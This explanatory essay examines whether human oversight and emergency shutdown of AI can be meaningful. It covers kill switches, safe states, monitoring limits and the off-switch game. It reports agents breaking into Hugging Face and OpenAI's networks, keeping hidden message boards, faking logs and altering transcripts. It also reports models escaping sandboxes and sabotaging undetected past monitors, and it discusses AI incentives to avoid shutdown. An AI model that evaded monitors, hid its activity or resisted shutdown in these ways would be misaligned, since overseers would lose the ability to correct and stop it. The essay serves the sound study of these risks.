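# Whether human oversight of AI can be meaningful: emergency shutdown and the preservation of human agency

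## What oversight, shutdown and human agency mean

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to monitor a system and intervene when needed to reduce the risk of harm. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In the United States, politicians have recently proposed a blunter measure, a compulsory "kill switch" that would let a company halt an AI system in an emergency. In some versions, a government official could order the company to use it. The idea comes from industry. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a short guide for policymakers, points out that refineries and chemical plants already have safety systems that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous.

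An office with such a switch might screen job applicants with software much like the system that *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) describes. Applicants record answers on video, the software scores their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice, and everyone above a threshold advances. Nobody, including the employer, gets an explanation of the scores. The office manager can shut the software off within a minute by revoking its password, but the staff can no longer say why any applicant is rejected and have stopped asking.

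The people in this office can easily stop the system, but they hardly direct what happens to the applicants, beyond having picked the threshold. Their situation shows that someone can be able to stop a system without being in charge of it. Most public argument about kill switches concerns the ability to stop a system.

### Switches, safe states and agency

A kill switch is any mechanism for halting an AI system quickly in an emergency, from revoking one password to cutting power to a data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral disruption. The word "switch" may also mislead. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who contrasts the one big switch in a factory with the AI version, which he calls "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

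Stopping a system is useful only if it ends up in a safe state, meaning that it does no further harm and leaves nothing dangerous half done. Plant engineers have used this idea for decades. Some processes are safe only while they keep running, and others must go through several steps to become safe, according to Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state ?*, an engineering guide that draws on the industrial standard IEC 61511. What counts as safe also depends on who is present. A self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions is safe enough if an adult is inside to notice the fault. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, observe that the same behaviour may not be adequate if the operator starts using the car to carry children, or parcels with nobody aboard.

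Human agency is people's capacity to form their own aims, judge for themselves and act on those judgements with effect. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) locates it in setting a system's goals and keeping final authority over crucial choices. A doctor who disputes an AI diagnosis lacks that authority if the software gives her no way to make her correction take effect. In the hiring scenario of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, the problem concerns aims instead. The software learned what a good employee looks like from videos of current staff and their performance reviews. The employer chose the cut-off, but the data largely determined what would score well.

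### Oversight and control

People and many laws use "oversight" and "control" almost interchangeably, but control is the power to determine what a system does while it runs, as distinct from reviewing it or answering for it. Manheim and Homewood base their paper on this difference. They take their definition of control from the literature on company boards, where it is the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", whereas overseeing means watching what others do.

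In this scheme, control happens before or during operation, through engineering and operating procedures such as a hard-coded limit, a sealed test environment, or a person whose approval the system needs. Oversight happens after the fact or at the level of management and policy, through audits, appeals, accident reports and legal liability. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight mostly helps people find and repair them or gives companies reasons to avoid the next one. When someone monitors a running system and intervenes, the monitoring is oversight and the intervention is control. Oversight can therefore prevent harm only if the overseer has a control to use, such as a kill switch.

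People can control a system without watching it, though. Nobody can step in between one pulse of a car's fuel injector and the next, but engineers have decided in advance what the injector may do. This works because the injector is simple and they could specify every relevant situation. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can do the same for a system whose context keeps changing or whose scope of action has no firm limits.

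This matters to legislators because a rule that requires "human oversight" sounds like a promise that someone will prevent harm, but a company can meet it with a quarterly audit. Even an excellent audit comes too late for harm that nobody can reverse. After-the-fact checks suit banking fairly well because a bank can often recover a fraudulent payment, but they can't undo a wrong dose given to a patient. Manheim and Homewood criticize the EU AI Act for presenting oversight as effective without evidence and without clearly defining what it requires, which leaves standards bodies to work that out. They add that no method of oversight is sufficient for some systems, because the system is too fast or nobody understands it well enough. A mandate can't change that and produces paperwork instead. They would have developers state, for each risk, which method they rely on, what it assumes and how it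 could fail.

As its authors concede, the scheme's labels depend partly on where management draws the boundary of the system. Suppose an inspector at the end of a production line rejects faulty goods. If the system includes only the machines, the inspector is overseeing it from outside, but if it also includes the inspector, the rejection is part of how the system controls its output. The practical question is whether anyone catches the fault before a customer gets hurt, and the choice of boundary doesn't change the answer.

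A human "in the loop" must approve each action, while a human "on the loop" watches and can step in. Neither term specifies whether the person can exercise any judgement. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which someone approves a decision that the computer has in effect already made, which puts "a veneer of human oversight" over an automated process. The law firm DLA Piper describes the same problem in compliance work, where the governance document puts a person "in the loop" but the actual workflow gives them little time or information. On-the-loop oversight can fail when attention or communication lapses, as still happens with aircraft autopilots, drug infusion pumps and industrial robots, despite strict limits and continuous human monitoring.

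### What successful oversight would achieve

In the summer of 2025, computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, to work out what makes oversight effective. According to the science news service idw, one concern they discussed was that accepting an AI's suggestion is much easier than raising a well-founded objection.

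*Keeping an Eye on AI* by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), the paper that came out of the seminar, defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to the job and train them rather than hope that somebody will happen to notice a problem. Several people often share the work. In a hospital, a radiologist may correct one AI-generated report, a developer may watch for a decline in accuracy over months, and a compliance officer may order retraining. This definition is broader than Manheim and Homewood's because it includes live intervention, and it is closer to how the law uses the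 word.

Under this definition, oversight is effective if harms become less likely and less severe. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this.

| Level | What people do | In a hospital where AI flags brain bleeds on scans |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence | The radiologist reads the scans when the software breaks down |
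| Error detection | Spot inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it | The radiologist notices a bleed that the software missed |
| Synergy | Override wrong outputs and rely on right ones, ideally until the pair outperforms either alone | The radiologist corrects the misses without discarding good flags |

A kill switch helps with handover, but only if somebody is ready to take over, and it doesn't help anyone spot an error. Synergy is even harder to achieve because people make mistakes too, and a supervisor who keeps overruling a good system adds risk. Our hiring office might, at best, manage a handover.

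Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that a human supervisor is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

Causal power means that the person can establish a "sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". A mere observer lacks it. So does anyone with only what the paper calls pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button, or an override that the organisation ignores by default. (A working button that would halt a whole production line is a real option, just an unattractive one.)

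Epistemic access means that the supervisor has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They need to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to, but their knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.

Self-control means that the person can decide on any course of action open to them and then follow through. Alcohol or lack of sleep can destroy it, and so can the job itself, since watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Someone who acts on reflex, such as by hitting the stop button milliseconds before a robot would injure a worker, still counts as self-controlled.

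Fitting intentions are "intentions that are fitting for their role", which here means wanting to reduce risk while giving due weight to other interests. A malicious overseer lacks such intentions, but an overseer with conflicting duties may lack them too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must guard against unfair rejections and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite people whom the software ranks lower.

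On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Conversely, a supervisor who lacks one of those three can't fairly be blamed. Gaube and colleagues think the most serious danger of badly designed oversight is that it gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, offers some experimental support for the connection between agency and responsibility. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. These findings concern how supervisors see their own part, and don't show that a real choice prevents crashes.

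The four conditions come from conceptual analysis and depend heavily on the words "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is intentional, since a factory robot and an admissions tool need different things, and they leave open how much effectiveness is enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, also asks for the power to intervene, relevant information and suitable intentions. According to the summary in Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), it adds that operators should be able to act "without fear of repercussions". This condition deserves more attention than it gets, because an employee who has to justify every override in writing, but never an approval, will soon learn to prefer approving.

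### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is a standard for the whole arrangement of people and machines, not only for the person at the controls. It grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and states agreed that humans must keep such control over lethal force but had no detailed account of what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied one by adapting a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The account has two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them answerable for its effects.

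Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain tracking and tracing with a mercury thermometer. The column rises and falls with temperature, not humidity, so it tracks what its owner wants to know. The reading can also be traced to the owner's understanding of what a rising column means. If the owner had never heard of mercury expanding, the thermometer would work just as well, but there would be no understanding to trace the reading back to.

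Good results don't prove that a system is tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the case of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake but turned out to be detecting snow in the background. The hiring software could similarly be relying on a confident tone of voice, and the office has no means of finding out.

The tracing condition is easy to fail because the same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Each group has only one kind of understanding, so nobody meets the condition. The same problem arises in the office example, where a software vendor takes the place of the programmers and a personnel department takes the place of the commanders.

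Some critics of autonomous weapons want a human to initiate every attack, while others reply that proper planning beforehand is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not fully agree with either side. They argue that control can work at a distance, through designers and lawmakers as well as operators, but they doubt that existing military procedures give commanders the understanding that tracing requires. A system with a flawless off switch can still fail both of their conditions. Meeting the conditions also does not make a system good, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it. The account leaves open whose reasons count in a given case, which is often what people disagree about, and Liu and Xu note that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition.

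### What a stop requires

Even the narrower power to stop a system in time requires more than a switch. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to act, have the authority to do so, halt the system safely, and be able to carry on without it. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a crude measure of supervision. By the same arithmetic, if each of these six conditions were met nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would be met only about 53 per cent of the time.

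Suppose the office's software starts rejecting nearly everyone over fifty. Each rejection looks normal by itself, so someone has to notice the pattern, and people tend to watch a system less closely when it usually works. Whoever notices must then work out whether the software is faulty or the batch of applicants is unusual. They may have to decide before they have all the information, as Nitzberg points out in Hall's article. Stopping the software also costs money. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND argues in the same article that incentives discourage using a kill switch even where building one is trivial.

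The party with technical control over a switch is not necessarily the system's developer or owner. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, anyone ordering a shutdown has to find out where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. In the office, the manager's password may stop new scores while rejection letters already in the queue still go out.

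McEachran argues in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) that a shutdown could disrupt daily work and that organisations need a plan for it. For this office, the plan depends mainly on whether anyone on the staff can still read and judge an application. If nobody can, the manager will hesitate to use the switch, however well it works.

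## How a running AI system is stopped

Suppose the hiring office adds an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as files, accounts and web services. The agent writes to applicants, books interviews and updates records. One morning it starts inviting people to interviews for jobs that don't exist. Getting back to normal work takes eight steps.

1. Detect. An applicant complains, or a monitoring program flags the messages.
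2. Verify. Someone checks that the invitations really are wrong and that the agent sent them.
3. Locate. They find out which agent is responsible, under which account and on whose computers.
4. Choose the narrowest action that will be enough. Here it might be to withdraw the agent's permission to send email while it goes on updating the calendar.
5. Execute. Whoever controls that permission withdraws it.
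6. Confirm. Someone checks that no more invitations go out.
7. Make safe. The staff cancel messages waiting in the queue and write to the people who received a false invitation.
8. Restart, once somebody has found the fault, fixed it and agreed that the agent may resume.

The order of the steps can change. If the agent were emptying a bank account, the office would do better to cut it off first and verify afterwards. Skipping a step is riskier than changing the order, and most of the failures described below happened at a step other than the fifth.

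### The model and the software around it

The agent's core is a model, the trained part of the system, which only produces output. If the task is to invite an applicant, the model produces text that serves as a request to send an email. Ordinary software reads the request, logs in to the office's mail account and sends the message.

In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) argues that people can impose a halt at the point where a program acts on the model's output. If a model writes an objection to its own shutdown, the text has no effect until a program acts on it. That program is conventional software, so whatever the model writes, people can use conventional measures such as revoking a credential (a password or digital key), closing an account or cutting a connection. Whether they can halt the system therefore depends largely on what the program is allowed to do and who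 controls its permissions.

In practice, several programs share this role, and each may have its own credentials. An agent that has obtained a second password still has it after the office revokes the first. Stopping the software also leaves the model intact, so anyone else with access can keep running it.

### Where a stop can act

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by level, from the chips and buildings that an AI system needs to the software and communication links through which it acts. At each level, at least one "intervention owner" has technical control of the switch, and both narrow and broad actions are possible. Some of the narrowest are already on sale in a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes. By blocking the credentials that an agent needs, the product can halt a single request, session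 or agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account.

| Where the stop acts | Narrow action | Broad action | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's sessions and credentials | Halt one request or session | Block every agent in a company's account | The company using the agent, or its software supplier |
| Access to the model | Cut off one customer | Withdraw the model from everyone | The developer, or whoever hosts the model |
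| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses | Network operators and the organisations they connect |
| Chips and data centres | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre | The data-centre operator |

A narrow action spares uninvolved people, but whoever orders it must know exactly where the problem is, while a broad action requires less knowledge but does more damage. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast two cases. In the first, a criminal misuses a commercial model, and the provider could block them by address or account. In the second, an agent has escaped a contained environment without its operator's knowledge, and owners may need to coordinate several broad measures at once.

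A company sometimes has no way to stop only some uses of an AI system. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access did not return until 1 July. A company that wants to be able to stop a system only for certain users, tasks or regions in an emergency has to build the means of separating them beforehand.

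Under the hardware proposals, chips would stop by default. In Hall's article, Mark Nitzberg suggests that every data-centre chip could require a "keep-alive" message each minute and stop if none arrived. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, which Axios also describes, would let chips run only with valid authorisation. This would help if nobody could reach the operator, but a fault in the signal could halt every hospital or bank that relied on those chips. Michael Vermeer of RAND tells Hall that a local cut-off is probably trivial, since "you literally unplug a cable", but that a global one is close to impossible. He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

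### Escalators, plants, railways and agents

Perez compares AI agents with three older kinds of machinery that people have had to learn to stop. An escalator is the simplest. Anyone can see the hazard, anyone may press the button, and stopping is generally safe. But in February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The button was available both times, but two cases can't prove that the campaign made the difference.

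A process plant is harder to stop because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive chemicals in check. Trained operators have to shut it down in a set order, with automatic protection as a backup. They also have to interpret alarms correctly. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded, operators attributed them to a familiar problem with condensate, and a toxic release killed four workers.

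On a railway, stopping one train endangers the next. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book told the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay detonators, small charges that exploded under the wheels of a following train. A driver who heard one had to stop and, if there was no further signal, assume danger. Modern passenger alarms also depend on communication. Between stations, pulling one alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody confirmed this to the passengers, who saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

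With AI agents, all these difficulties can occur together. Stopping an agent may require steps in a particular order and the involvement of several organisations, because the developer, the company using the agent and the infrastructure operator can each halt only part of the system. Unlike an escalator or a train, an agent may also resist being stopped, and it may corrupt the evidence people would use to decide whether to stop it.

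Deciding who should be able to stop an agent is also difficult. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. A big red button that anyone could press would be ideal there. But he also cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. Letting anyone stop an agent means attackers can stop it too, while restricting that power to verified people may lock out someone facing an emergency.

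Perez says that real cases can combine features of several kinds. The office's original scoring software is closer to the escalator, because switching it off hurts nobody immediately, but the agent that books interviews has some of the railway's problems.

### Harm from an abrupt halt

In July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, their pressure leaked away and the train began to roll. It derailed and caught fire, killing forty-seven people.

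Shutting down the burning engine was reasonable, but it removed something that was holding the rest of the train in place. The Canadian regulator responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

Similarly, Perez mentions that a halted AI agent can leave behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent, each of which somebody must resolve. An agent halted midway through moving customer records might leave some in the old database, some in the new one and a few in neither.

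Machinery standards distinguish a category 0 stop, which removes power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power. An office could give its AI agent the equivalent of a category 1 stop by letting it finish or undo its current task before revoking its credentials. This is sensible if the agent is confused, but an agent that may be doing deliberate damage could use the extra time to do more, so the operator may have to cut it off immediately and accept that the task could be left half-finished.

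Restarting also needs rules. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, they let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. They set no end date for the ban in advance, and lifted it in November 2020 after specifying the corrective work each aircraft needed before flying again.

Some AI testers now do something similar. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside their task. It paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes it had promised before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. In October it announced that it had made these changes and could resume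 most testing. AISI both set the conditions and decided when it had met them, with support from the national cybersecurity agency, so this was a weaker check than an aviation regulator provides.

### Finding what to stop: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company detected the attack with a system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine security data. Staff closed the entry points, revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. They then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

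Hugging Face could stop the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and at the time of the disclosure it still didn't know which model the attacker was using. Staff first tried to investigate with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the filters couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff then switched to a model they could run on their own computers.

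The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to start stopping the test runs, and on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, it connected the runs to the intrusion. In the meantime the agents had kept going, attacking OpenAI's own internal networks between 13 and 19 July and gaining administrator access to a research cluster.

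For several days, the company that knew about the harm could only block the agents from its own systems. OpenAI could have switched them off but didn't know they were responsible, so a kill switch would not have helped until someone at OpenAI found out.

OpenAI had earlier opportunities to intervene. One of its teams saw unauthorised internet access in late May, and also saw an agent leaving messages for others on an improvised message board. In early July, heavy agent activity brought down an internal server. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which unintentionally erased the message board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI says the leaders of the response hadn't known about the first board, so they had repaired the server without finding out what was happening. In a letter to the company's chief executive, the Texas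 congressman Greg Casar (2026) points out that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company let testing continue both times.

### OpenAI's emergency process

Casar and other members of Congress had written to OpenAI in August about the incident and its safeguards. OpenAI replied in a letter dated 31 August, which Casar's office published on 2 September with the release *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). According to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), OpenAI told lawmakers that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities" and that it would monitor more closely which tools the systems use and what steps they take. OpenAI did not supply the attack logs Casar had requested.

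OpenAI described the current process in the 26 August public account that the letter referred to. A monitoring system reads an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. If the monitor classifies the agent's behaviour as misaligned or dangerous, it pages researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

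Under this rule, doubt is a reason to stop the run, much as silence was for the Victorian train driver. This is better than letting a run continue until somebody proves it is dangerous. But the rule is an internal expectation that OpenAI can relax, and timing starts only when the page is sent.

Thirty minutes is also a long time for software. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute completes 20 × 30 = 600 actions before the check has to end. In general, the number of actions an agent completes before it stops is

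*actions = rate × (time to detect + time to verify + time to execute)*

so if detection had already taken 15 minutes, the total would be 900. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. At the same assumed rate, that many would complete 420,000 actions in half an hour.

The delay was longer in a real case, described in an OpenAI report that David Rein (2026) links to in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*. An agent reached an external chatbot, and monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, so faster detection would have saved at most that long. A person began reviewing it three minutes after the flag, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, enough time for 3,000 more actions at 20 a minute.

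The number of actions is a poor measure of harm, because a single deletion may matter more than six hundred file searches. A 30-minute check is therefore tolerable if staff can reverse whatever the agent does in the meantime. If they can't, the software needs to hold the action until someone has checked it. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring can stall risky actions in this way.

### Automatic triggers

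OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with milder responses for lesser ones. The argument for automation is that a program can respond faster than a person. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged 94.7 per cent of an agent's violations in advance, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. For an agent taking 20 steps a minute, that is about 11 seconds' warning, which is enough for a program to act on but too short for an engineer who has just been paged.

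Automatic monitors also halt harmless sessions, and these false alarms can far outnumber justified halts when real emergencies are rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, ten of which go badly wrong. If its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will halt about 1,000 harmless sessions to stop nine dangerous ones, so fewer than one halt in a hundred will be justified. Each unjustified halt may leave a half-finished task for somebody to clean up. The company can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more of the dangerous sessions.

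Automation also shifts the decision from the person on duty to whoever chose the threshold. That choice is made in advance for every case, so the person on duty can no longer take account of something the designers didn't foresee. This is acceptable for the pressure in a chemical reactor, but a threshold for misalignment is much harder to define.

One compromise is to pause the agent automatically and have a person check afterwards. This reverses OpenAI's present order, in which the agent may keep working during the check. A false alarm would then idle the agent for up to half an hour, which is acceptable for a research experiment but perhaps not for an agent that manages hospital beds. Process plants combine the two approaches. An operator responds to an alarm first, and the plant shuts down automatically if the reading gets worse.

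Automatic safety systems also need protection from attack. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

### Monitoring is getting harder

Both the 30-minute check and the automatic trigger depend on a monitor detecting a problem. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the frontier models AISI tests before release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,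 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers anticipated.

A monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down its reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

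In another experiment, AISI told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models and 32 per cent for a newer model code-named DERWENT. Mythos refused the task in 64 per cent of trials, which the 45 per cent figure excludes, so its undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all trials. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions. These results don't give the odds of an undetected escape in ordinary use, but they suggest that a monitor that worked well last year may not work as well on this year's models.

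OpenAI calculates that the current version of its monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but no such monitor was running on those tests. OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring techniques, so the calculation may be weak evidence of how well they would work against an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic's results on simulated sabotage were less encouraging, according to Axios's report on the company's risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Of 40 specially designed attacks, half escaped the monitor in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time.

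Rein, of the evaluation group METR, thinks current systems are still relatively bad at hiding what they do, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. He wants developers to treat the tools that record this evidence as security-critical, because an agent that can alter them can mislead everyone who relies on them. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack have already found agents faking records of their tool use and trying to alter transcripts, according to Casar's letter.

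### How often harmful systems are stopped

Perez also tried to find out how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He took about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, and had two language models from different laboratories code each one independently, under a protocol fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 970 of these, or roughly 80 per cent, the system was not stopped.

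When a system could have been stopped but wasn't, what was missing depended on what the system did. For informational, economic or societal harms, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, the gap was mostly legal or institutional. Somebody had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and for agents, the gap was mostly the technical ability to stop the system. A law requiring every developer to install a kill switch would therefore address the second group much better than the first. The hiring office is in the first group because it has the password but no rule about who should use it and when.

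The 80 per cent figure needs careful reading because the database probably contains too few successful stops. A system that somebody stops early may never cause a reportable incident. The database also includes harms such as a single published deepfake, where there may be nothing left running by the time anyone notices.

Using language models as coders adds its own uncertainty. Two models can agree because the answer is clear or because similar training has given them the same blind spots, and their agreement alone isn't enough to tell which. They also work from accounts that people wrote for other purposes, which may not mention that an engineer shut a system down. The findings on missing authority and missing technology are probably less secure than the basic count, because whether a stop occurred is a question of fact, while deciding whether one would have been possible, and what prevented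 it, requires a judgement about events that never happened.

Perez found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous. He also found that agents often lacked the technical means of being stopped, but that finding covers only the cases in which nobody stopped them, so the two are compatible. More autonomous systems may be stopped more often simply because people notice a driverless car dragging a pedestrian but don't notice a biased score.

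## Whether an AI system will accept being stopped

Most of the stopping methods described so far, such as revoking a password, don't need the AI system's cooperation. But a capable agent might act beforehand in ways that make a shutdown less likely or harder to carry out. The hiring office therefore also has to worry about what its booking agent does before anyone tries to revoke the password.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) illustrates the difference with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero doesn't know that people can shut it down, and it has no way to prevent them, so its goals don't affect whether it stops. An agent's goals do affect this if it knows that people can shut it down and is able to interfere. Researchers often say that such an agent "wants" or "prefers" something, meaning that it acts as if it did. Their arguments don't require it to have feelings.

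### Why most goals favour staying on

A system can't make progress on a goal once it is off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who applies this to fetching coffee, curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi, and sums it up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A system that plans well enough to see that a shutdown would stop it from fetching the coffee has a reason to avoid the shutdown, even if it has no survival instinct.

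A system may also have an incentive to shut itself down. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) considers a reinforcement learner, a system that learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, and assumes that it collects 0 after a shutdown. If its expected reward from continuing is 5, a shutdown would reduce its total by 5, so it does better by avoiding one. If its expected reward is -5, it does better by switching itself off. It has an incentive to interfere unless the expected reward is exactly 0.

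This establishes an incentive, but other incentives may outweigh it, and the system might not plan far enough ahead to notice it. Much of the theoretical work therefore looks for designs that would remove the incentive or reliably override it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for a system that would keep its off switch for its own reasons. In their game, the system's only aim is to do what is valuable to a person, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is U, and it has three options:

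- act at once and bypass the person, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, by proposing the action and leaving the person free to allow it or switch the system off.

The system compares expected values, which are averages weighted by probability and written E[...]. Acting has an expected value of E[U], so if the system doesn't defer, the highest expected value it can get is the larger of E[U] and 0, written max(E[U], 0).

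Now suppose the person is a perfect judge, who allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, or max(U, 0), and deferring is worth the average of that. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0, its average can't be smaller than E[U] or 0 either:

*E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)*

Deferring is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could turn out either way.

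Suppose the office's booking agent has drafted a batch of invitations and estimates an 80 per cent chance that the list is right. Sending the invitations is worth +10 if the list is right and −20 if it is wrong.

*acting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4*

*deferring to a perfect judge: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8*

The extra 4 is the expected loss that the person prevents, so the agent is better off by its own standards with a working off switch.

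Real people make mistakes. Let f be the rate at which the person wrongly stops good batches, and m the rate at which they miss bad ones. Deferring is then worth

*0.8 × 10 × (1 − f) + 0.2 × (−20) × m = 8(1 − f) − 4m*

This beats acting, which is worth 4, only when 2f + m is below 1.

| The person | f | m | 2f + m | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges perfectly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Is careful but fallible | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6 |
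| Approves everything | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Misses most bad batches and stops a few good ones | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

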